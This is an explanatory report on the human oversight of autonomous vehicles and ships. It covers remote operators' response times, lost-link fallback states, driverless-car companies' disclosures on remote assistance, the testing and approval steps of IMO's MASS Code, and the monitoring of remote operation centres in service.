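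German law defines the role of a remote technical supervisor, who can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or switch off its autonomous driving function. The vehicle must warn the supervisor early enough to respond, but the law doesn't specify a number of seconds, much like IMO's "ample time". If the vehicle reaches its limits or loses the radio link, it must enter a minimal-risk condition, such as stopping in a safe place with its hazard lights on. After an automatic stop, a person has to assess the situation. The Federal Motor Transport Authority issues the operating permit, and the authority responsible under state law approves the area where the vehicle may drive.

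Germany has a separate regulation for remotely driven vehicles. It requires a defined operating area, including its network coverage, and a function that brings the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that the regulation does not specify in detail how this function must work.

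### A safe stop without the operator

Brettin and colleagues start with a driverless car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle. It calls a remote operator, who steers it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator cannot stop the car, and the backup is the car's own software, which was not designed for roadworks.

In earlier work, several of the same researchers concluded that braking in a straight line could be unsafe, after simulating a remotely driven car that stopped on an urban road with another car behind it. The British guidance document BSI Flex 1886 also describes stopping in a straight line as unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. Under this guidance, the vehicle should have enough self-driving ability on board to reach a safer condition when the link fails.

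Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can make a suitable stop without the operator. A dedicated system, separate from the main driving software, could do this. It would only need to find a safe way to stop at the roadworks, not drive through them. If it could not do that in heavy snow, remote driving would not be permitted in heavy snow, even with a good mobile signal.

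This means the safety case has to show that the vehicle can cope when the connection fails, rather than that the connection almost never fails, which is nearly impossible to show when someone else runs the mobile network. Network measurements are still useful for deciding where the service will run smoothly. The vehicle also has to detect when it is leaving the permitted conditions, or the operator may drive it out of them without realising.

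The main objection is that the proposal may only move the difficulty, because a system that can stop safely in any roadworks needs to recognise workers, barriers and temporary lanes, which the main software struggled with. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that remote operation could then no longer extend a vehicle's range without limit. Their paper is a preprint that presents a concept and a worked example, so it does not show how well such a system would perform. One of its four authors works for Vay, a remote-driving company, and knows the practical problems, but the company has an interest in how regulators treat them.

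The operational envelope for ships includes what human operators can do, whereas Brettin and colleagues limit the vehicle's operation to conditions in which it can still bring itself to safety.

### What driverless vehicle companies disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Six carry passengers or are developing vehicles to do so, and Aurora runs driverless trucks. Their letters, and later answers in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), give the following picture:

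| Company | What remote staff can do | Average one-way delay | If the link fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms | Not described |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | Stays in or moves to a safe position and stops |
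| Nuro | Give limited input | 200 ms | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advise, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed | Not described |
| Waymo | Advise, and prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Drives on until it can pull over |
| Zoox | Advise | Worst case 333 ms | Can pull over by itself |

None of the companies claims that its remote staff prevent collisions in real time. Aurora (2026) made it a design requirement that a truck's safety should not be affected if a remote specialist does not answer. Tesla allows staff to control a car directly only to move it out of a bad position, and they can begin only when the car is stationary. Waymo had never used its 2 mph function outside training when it wrote its letter.

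The delays in the table cover only the network. Waymo put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", which includes the time a person takes to look at the situation. It also said that the car resolves most requests before anyone replies.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reported that all seven companies declined to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. Without the number of requests, nobody outside the company can judge whether that is enough. Suppose all 3,000 cars are in service and each request takes 30 seconds. If each car requests help once an hour, 25 agents are busy on average. If each requests help every 15 minutes, Waymo would need 100 agents, 30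 more than it has on duty.

Many vehicles can also request help at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars sent requests for confirmation at unlit traffic lights. Waymo acknowledged that the surge caused a backlog and that slow responses added to congestion. The stopped cars were mainly a nuisance, although they could also block an ambulance. Waiting for a response could be much more dangerous for ships in a busy strait.

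The companies also argue that bad advice is harmless because the vehicle will reject it. The senator's office disputes this, citing a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but checking an answer is much harder when the car requested it because its own assessment was uncertain.

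Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to describe an outside audit of its remote assistance. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD visited one of its centres and checked its training and practices against industry guidance. The audit is better evidence than a company's own description, but it does not show how often staff give wrong answers. There were no federal standards for remote assistance when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) reported its findings and announced planned legislation on delays, qualifications and reporting.

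### Aircraft, trains, cars and ships compared

| | Uncrewed aircraft | Driverless train | Driverless taxi | Example ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time available** | Up to 60 seconds from a corrective alert to loss of safe separation | No human response needed to stop; usually minutes afterwards | Often only seconds before a collision; longer once stopped | 67 to 400 seconds in the encounters described earlier |
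| **Safe stopping state** | None in the air; it has to land | Stopped on reserved track | Parked out of traffic, if it can get there | Stopped or anchored, if there is room |
| **Dependence on the link** | High if only the pilot can choose avoidance manoeuvres | Low for safety, because losing it triggers the brakes | Low by design for assistance, high for remote driving | High wherever the ship cannot stop safely by itself |
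| **Credit given to the human** | Large: the pilot keeps the aircraft well clear | None for keeping trains apart; some for recovery after a stop | None for avoiding collisions; some for advice | Large where the ship has no room to stop, small elsewhere |

An autonomous ship most resembles an aircraft in open traffic, because both depend on what other vehicles do. The ship has more time, but its operator also needs much longer to understand the situation.

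### What ships can borrow

Shipping has no counterpart to aviation's agreed pilot model. IMO or a group of flag States could define one for remote operators, with separate delays for noticing an alert, understanding it, consulting others and sending the order. Owners would have to use the agreed response times unless they could show their own operators were faster. The model should also include operators who never respond, because Stroeve and colleagues note that non-response strongly affects how well collision avoidance works in crewed aircraft.

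The aviation model also includes consultation before acting, which the 210 seconds assumed for the example ship leaves out. An operator might call the other ship or ask the master before turning. If that added 60 seconds, the median time needed would rise to 270 seconds. With the same spread as before, the share of interventions that miss the 400-second deadline would rise from 10% to about 22%. The owner could solve this as aviation does, by setting a warning level at which the operator acts first and calls afterwards.

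A lost-link rule would be cheaper to adopt. For the example ship, it might have four parts, with invented times:

1. After 10 seconds without a valid signal, the onboard system takes over any steering that the operator was doing.
2. After one minute, the ship broadcasts that it has lost contact with its operator.
3. After six minutes, or earlier if the situation requires it, the ship enters a fallback state.
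4. When the link returns, the ship stays in that state until an operator has checked the situation and confirmed that it can continue.

The owner should give this plan to ports and vessel traffic services before the voyage. Much of the value of the aircraft's rule comes from other people knowing what the aircraft will do.

Ships can also adopt the principle behind driverless taxis, that the vehicle never needs a person to respond within seconds. In Brettin and colleagues' terms, an operator ashore would steer the example ship only where the ship could reach a fallback state without the link. Unless a tug stood by, this would rule out some harbour approaches, including ones where owners most want to use remote control. Like the automatic stop described earlier, the fallback must not depend on anything whose failure triggered the request for help, such as cameras blinded by fog.

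### What does not transfer

The response times themselves do not transfer to ships, because few stretches of sea have the kind of support that pilots have. A pilot who takes five seconds to plan a turn has a display that marks the safe headings, and often an air traffic controller already keeping other aircraft apart.

Railway signalling reserves the track ahead of a train, but nobody reserves the water ahead of a ship. A port could do something similar by closing a narrow channel to other traffic while the example ship passes, but it would have to enforce the closure against yachts and fishing boats. Even then, wind and current would move the ship after it stopped.

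When Motional's staff cannot solve a stranded taxi's problem remotely, the company sends someone to the car. The example ship might be hours from the nearest tug, so its fallback state has to last much longer, possibly in worsening weather.

The taxi companies' argument about bad advice would also fail on a ship. It depends on the vehicle being able to refuse a person's suggestion, and a ship with the immediate override that IMO wants could obey a mistaken operator. The owner therefore has to include the operator's wrong orders as a hazard in the safety case.

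## Testing the assumptions before approval and keeping them true in service

The safety case for the example ship assumes that an operator responds to a steering failure within four minutes. The owner cannot test that assumption as it stands, because it leaves open when the clock starts, which operators it covers and how often they may be late. A testable version would be: "After at least 95% of steering alerts, an effective stop order reaches the engine controls within eight minutes, whichever operator is on watch, at any hour, while that person supervises one ship." The eight minutes are the time available, so a response that takes five no longer counts as a failure. (All figures without a named source are illustrative.)

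The owner also has to set the pass criteria before the first drill. If 5% of responses were late, operators would pass each test below only about one time in twenty, so a pass is good evidence that the true share of late responses is lower.

| Drills | Late responses allowed | Chance of passing if 5% are late | Chance of passing if 1% are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 76% |
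| 124 | 2 | 5% | 87% |

With the spread of response times assumed earlier, about 5% of responses on the example ship take longer than eight minutes. Its operators barely meet the claim and would almost certainly fail any of these tests. If the alert gave them about eleven minutes instead of eight, only 1% of responses would be late and they would have a reasonable chance of passing.

The calculation treats every drill as independent, which is doubtful when the same six people do all of them. If one of the six responded late half the time and the others never did, about 8% of all responses would be late, but half the responses on that person's watches would be late. The test report should therefore give results for each operator.

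### From the simulator to a ship without a crew

Simulation usually comes first because it is cheap and puts nobody at risk. Software can run the navigation system and a model of the operator through a million encounters overnight, and real operators can practise emergencies that no one would stage at sea. But a simulator contains only what its programmers put in, and its ship may handle better than the real one. If the simulated ship stops in 900 metres and the real one needs 1,050, the operator has about 24 seconds less at 12 knots than in the simulator. IMO recommends simulations or model tests before the first full-scale test, but says that simulation should not replace full-scale testing.

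Timed drills in the real ROC show how long the centre's own staff take to respond with their usual screens and interruptions. The owner can send a false steering alert during an ordinary watch and divert the operator's order to a test receiver so that it doesn't affect the ship. But operators who get sixteen false alerts a month and hardly ever a real one may treat the real one as a drill.

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system, or feeding it bad data, to see how the rest reacts. IMO's list for the test plan includes unexpected inputs, their order and timing, and the ship's fallback states. IMO also tells owners to avoid creating new hazards while testing. Testing single faults is manageable, but forty possible faults form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. At half an hour each, the pairs would take 390 hours and the groups of three almost seven months of continuous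 testing. The owner therefore has to test most combinations in simulation and a few at sea, preferably those whose faults share a cause, such as a power failure.

In shadow operation, a crew on board commands the ship while operators in the ROC receive the same alerts and record the orders they would have given. This exposes the operators to real weather, traffic and false alerts. However, a good crew acts early, so if the officer on the bridge turns away from a ferry at five miles, nobody learns whether the operator ashore would have turned in time. The two decisions can at least be compared if the operator records an order before being able to see what the crew did.

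The owner can then remove the crew in stages:

| Stage | People on board | What the ROC does | Before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full crew, in command | Records orders without sending them | Its orders would have been safe and in time |
| 2 | Full crew, ready to take over | Sends the orders | The crew has not had to correct an order for six months |
| 3 | Two people, who act only in danger | Runs the ship | The ship has reached its fallback states without their help |
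| 4 | Nobody, in daylight with a tug nearby | Runs the ship | Results match those of stage 3 |

Each stage also removes a safeguard that the earlier results depended on. If an engineer tightens a leaking pipe during a routine round, the leak triggers no alert and the ROC never learns of it. In stages 2 and 3 the crew should therefore log every small repair and all advice given over the radio, and the owner should ask what would have happened without each intervention.

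### Why rare events escape these tests

If the steering on ships like this fails once in five years, a year of shadow operation has only an 18% chance of including a real steering failure. Encounters that need an operator are more common, at about ten a year, but one ship would still need six years to collect 59 of them. Ten identical ships with the same software and similar routes could collect them in about seven months.

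Accidents are even rarer. Showing with 95% confidence that a ship runs aground less than once in 1,000 years takes about 3,000 years of sailing without a grounding. The ship's software would change many times in that period, so most of the record would come from earlier versions.

A more practical method is to combine the frequency of a fault with the results of staged failures. If steering fails once in five years and, as calculated earlier, 2% of those failures end in a grounding, a steering failure will ground the ship about once in 250 years. With the 9% figure, which allows for a common-cause failure, the interval falls to about 55 years. These estimates depend heavily on how closely the staged failures resemble real ones, and the method does not cover faults that nobody thought to stage.

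### Five steps to approval

Chapter 6 and annex 1 of the MASS Code divide approval into five steps, which may overlap:

1. **Preliminary design development.** The submitter provides the ConOps, early design documents and a high-level risk assessment, and drafts the approval basis, which contains the requirements that the ship will have to meet.
2. **Preliminary design approval.** A fuller risk assessment, the division of tasks between people and machines, and the test plan follow.
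3. **Testing.** The submitter sends each test procedure to the flag State beforehand and a report afterwards that links the results to the plan.
4. **Final approval.** The submitter brings the evidence together and shows that the ship meets the approval basis.
5. **Operation.** The flag State may attach conditions that keep the ship as safe as it was at approval.

The claim about eight minutes belongs in the approval basis. According to IMO, the design should be clear enough by the end of the second step to set performance criteria that tests can check. IMO also expects the approval basis to change considerably during the process, and test results are one reason to change it. Such a change is sensible when a trial reveals a missing requirement, but an owner whose operators took nine minutes could also propose raising the limit to ten. The flag State should accept this only if something else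 has changed, such as a route further from the shore that leaves more time.

### Separate certificates for ship and centre

The ship and the ROC get separate certificates, and an ROC needs one for each ship it operates. The flag State or an organisation it recognises, often a classification society, issues the certificates after surveyors test the ship's functions, the ROC and the connection between the two. Surveyors return for annual, intermediate and renewal surveys, and can check the operational records at the annual surveys.

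A ship can start operating before final approval under a provisional certificate, which covers a fixed period and area. First, the submitter must test the individual systems, and the flag State must accept any simulation results and the updated design documents. IMO also wants extra safeguards during the tests, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. The example ship could operate for six months on one coastal route with a crew aboard. Much of the evidence for final approval therefore comes from a ship with more protection than the finished one will have.

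A certificate lapses if the owner misses a survey or moves the ship to another flag. If an ROC loses its certificate for one ship, the flag State should review that ship's own certificate and any others it has issued to the same centre. This review does not cover certificates issued by other flag States. A centre that serves ships under three flags could lose one certificate for slow responses without the other two flag States knowing, unless the owners' contracts required the centre to inform those States.

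The Code also allows a separate company to run an ROC under its own safety management system. That company would then own the response-time records that the shipowner's safety case depends on, so the owner should secure access to them from the start.

### Certifying a remote operations centre

Certifying each ship separately could mean repeating the same hazard analysis for every ship that joins a remote operation centre (ROC). In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) propose reusing part of this work through a database of hazards for a generic ROC, covering both equipment and people. They argue that existing methods concentrate on the ship and treat the ROC as one of its functions. They derive the hazard categories from a diagram of the functions that a ship and an ROC share, and make a preliminary assessment of which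 methods could fill the database.

The methods they review would find different problems on the example ship:

| Method | How it works | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Takes each part and asks how it can fail | The alarm server crashes |
| Fault tree analysis | Starts from an accident and works back to combinations of causes | The ship grounds because the steering and the link fail together |
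| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Looks for unsafe control actions, even when no part has failed | The operator sends a correct order too late |
| SHERPA, a method for predicting human error | Breaks a task into steps and asks what can go wrong at each | The operator selects the wrong ship |
| EMSA's Risk-based Assessment Tool (RBAT) | Identifies situations in which the ROC must step in and rates the safeguards | The operator lacks the information to act |

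Few researchers have applied such methods to ROCs. Neurohr and colleagues cite a literature review in which STPA was the only method applied with explicit attention to communication between ship and shore. RBAT does include the ROC, and its safeguard ratings account for response time and workload. These ratings are qualitative, so an owner would still need the drills to support them.

A shared database would help owners remember hazards they might otherwise forget, such as a fire alarm emptying the control room. It could be less useful as evidence of how often hazards occur. The hazard "operator responds too late" applies to every centre, but its frequency depends on the ship, the route and the people on watch. A long ready-made list might also discourage owners from looking for their own hazards. The work is a concept paper with a preliminary comparison of methods, so the gain in efficiency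 has yet to be demonstrated.

Classification societies already have rules that cover parts of the problem. Neurohr and colleagues summarise those of DNV, one of the largest. Under its 2024 framework, autonomous and remotely operated ships should be at least as safe as conventional ones. The framework has separate class notations (entries that record what a society has approved) for navigation, engineering, operations and safety. Each notation specifies how the function operates and where it is controlled, so an owner cannot use evidence about a remotely supervised engine room to obtain the notation for navigation. A DNV guideline sets out a process for approving new concepts. A separate standard lists the skills that remote operators need in communication, navigation, machinery and cargo, and a companion document covers schemes for certifying these operators.

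### *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese*

Three Norwegian ships show how slowly crews are removed in practice. *Yara Birkeland* is an electric container ship that carries fertiliser from a plant in Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik. Her owner, Yara, says she makes the 11-nautical-mile trip in about an hour, two and a half times a week on average. That is roughly 130 sailings a year, so experience builds up slowly even in a busy test programme.

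In 2021 Kongsberg, which supplied the ship's new technology, announced two years of testing before the ship would be certified as autonomous. The ship made its first fully autonomous voyage in March 2023, under human supervision. A year later there were still people on the bridge at all times, as the law required, although the crew had shrunk from five to three, according to Kongsberg. Yara also blamed "regulatory issues" for the crew of three. Both companies have an interest in presenting the technology as ready and the rules as the obstacle. Technical readiness and regulation are hard to separate, since a regulator needs convincing evidence before it lets a ship sail without a crew.

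The ship's ROC is in Horten and belongs to Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen. The ROC's staff also look after *Marit* and *Therese*, two electric vessels of the grocery wholesaler ASKO. In 2024 Kongsberg said they monitor the ships, send engineers to fix problems and take remote control if necessary.

The first job to move ashore was the chief engineer's, which already consists largely of monitoring. DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority were to oversee a test period. Kongsberg expected full approval in 2024, but Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* dates approval for one vessel to July 2025 and for two per operator to October 2025. A trial with three vessels began in February 2026, after internal tests.

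All three ships still had bridge teams during the first shift of that trial, and the technician ashore said of his work that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". That is a good reason not to treat the trial as evidence for an uncrewed ship. The trial also tested the supervision of machinery, and an operator who handles three engine rooms well might not be able to keep three ships clear of traffic.

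Workboat365 mentions no incident or remote takeover in the trial, but it does not give response times or the number of alerts and interventions. Readers cannot tell from the article whether the technician handled many problems well or had hardly any to handle. The article also lists the approvals but not the argument behind them.

Research projects have gone further for short periods. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (2026) mentions an autonomous voyage that remote operators monitored in June 2026 as part of the SEAMLESS project. A voyage like this shows that the parts work together, but as a statistical test of reliability, one success in one attempt rules out only failure rates above 95%.

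### When a second ship joins

Under the Code, any change to the initial assumptions, systems or equipment that alters the ConOps may reopen an approval, and the owner must repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The Code gives the example of adding a second ship to an ROC, which Massterly did.

Much of the example ship's evidence would still apply if its operator also supervised a second ship. The second ship does not affect how the first detects a steering failure or stops by itself, and the link tests remain valid unless the two ships share the link's capacity. The drill results would not carry over, because operators did the drills with one ship on their screens. With the call rates assumed earlier, about 5% of one ship's calls come while the operator is busy with the other. If the operator finishes the first job before turning to the second, about 70% of those calls get a late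 response. These late responses would use up more than three of the five percentage points that a 95% claim allows for failures, and the example ship's operators have none to spare.

The owner would therefore need new drills with overlapping alerts, or a second operator on call. The Code's list of documents for such a change includes an updated risk assessment, task summary and approval basis, but test reports appear only under the testing step, so it is not entirely clear whether the Code requires new drills. Surveyors should check that the ship and the ROC still comply after major modifications, and a flag State would do well to ask for timed results then.

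Software updates can also invalidate evidence. An update might reduce false alerts by waiting longer before raising any alert. Replaying recorded encounters through the new version would show whether alerts come later. IMO wants the ConOps re-evaluated after hardware, software, operational or management changes. But some assumptions fail without anyone changing the ship or the ROC, for example if three experienced operators resign in one summer or a ferry company doubles its service across the route.

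### Monitoring in service

To catch such changes, the owner has to keep measuring what the safety case assumes. The Code asks companies to monitor the performance of autonomous and remote functions, but sets no limits for response times or alert rates. The owner could propose some with the original safety case:

| What to log | What the safety case assumes | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to effective order | 1% of responses are late | Two late responses in a block of 20 |
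| Alerts per watch | Six | An average above nine for a month |
| Calls that overlap with another ship's | 5% | More than 10% in three months |
| Good manoeuvres that operators override | 2% | More than 5% in six months |
| Entries into a fallback state | All succeed | One failure, which also suspends uncrewed operation |

The first limit is based on the assumption that the alert now leaves eleven minutes. If 1% of responses are still late, two or more late responses will occur by chance in about 2% of blocks, causing a false alarm. If the share has risen to 10%, the limit detects the increase in about 61% of blocks. Reopening the case after a single late response would detect it in 88%, but would also cause a false alarm in 18% of blocks where the share was still 1%. The stricter limit may be worth the extra false alarms where the ship has no safe place to stop.

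The example ship would take two years to have twenty real encounters that need help, so the owner has to continue the drills after approval and report them separately from real events. The Code's 30-day minimum for keeping logs is also too short for this purpose, since the ship averages less than one such encounter a month. The owner should keep recordings of every intervention for years.

The definition of a near miss should not depend on someone admitting a mistake. It could include any order that arrives with less than a minute to spare, and any vessel that passes closer than planned. Software can search the logs for these. Replaying each one in the simulator without the operator's order would show whether the intervention prevented an accident, made no difference or made matters worse, which a count of interventions alone would not show.

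### The road to a mandatory code

IMO plans to collect this kind of experience internationally before the Code becomes binding. The U.S. Coast Guard expects the Maritime Safety Committee to finalise the framework for this "experience-building phase" at its next session, in December 2026. IMO says only that the committee is due to re-establish a working group at that session to develop the framework.

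Annex 17 of the committee's report sets out three lines of work: collecting data, analysing them, and drafting the mandatory code together with a new SOLAS chapter XVI. The data would go into a common repository on an agreed template, and IMO would publish several summaries and a comprehensive report. Drafting is due to start in 2028. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the deadline for adoption and 1 January 2032 as the planned date of entry into force. The road map includes a check on whether the code is mature enough, which could move the final date.

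The template will largely determine how useful the data are for safety cases. If flag States report only accidents, a small fleet will produce too few to learn from. Response times, late orders and failed fallbacks can be recorded much more often, and if every ROC measured them the same way, IMO could use them for a standard model of operator response times.
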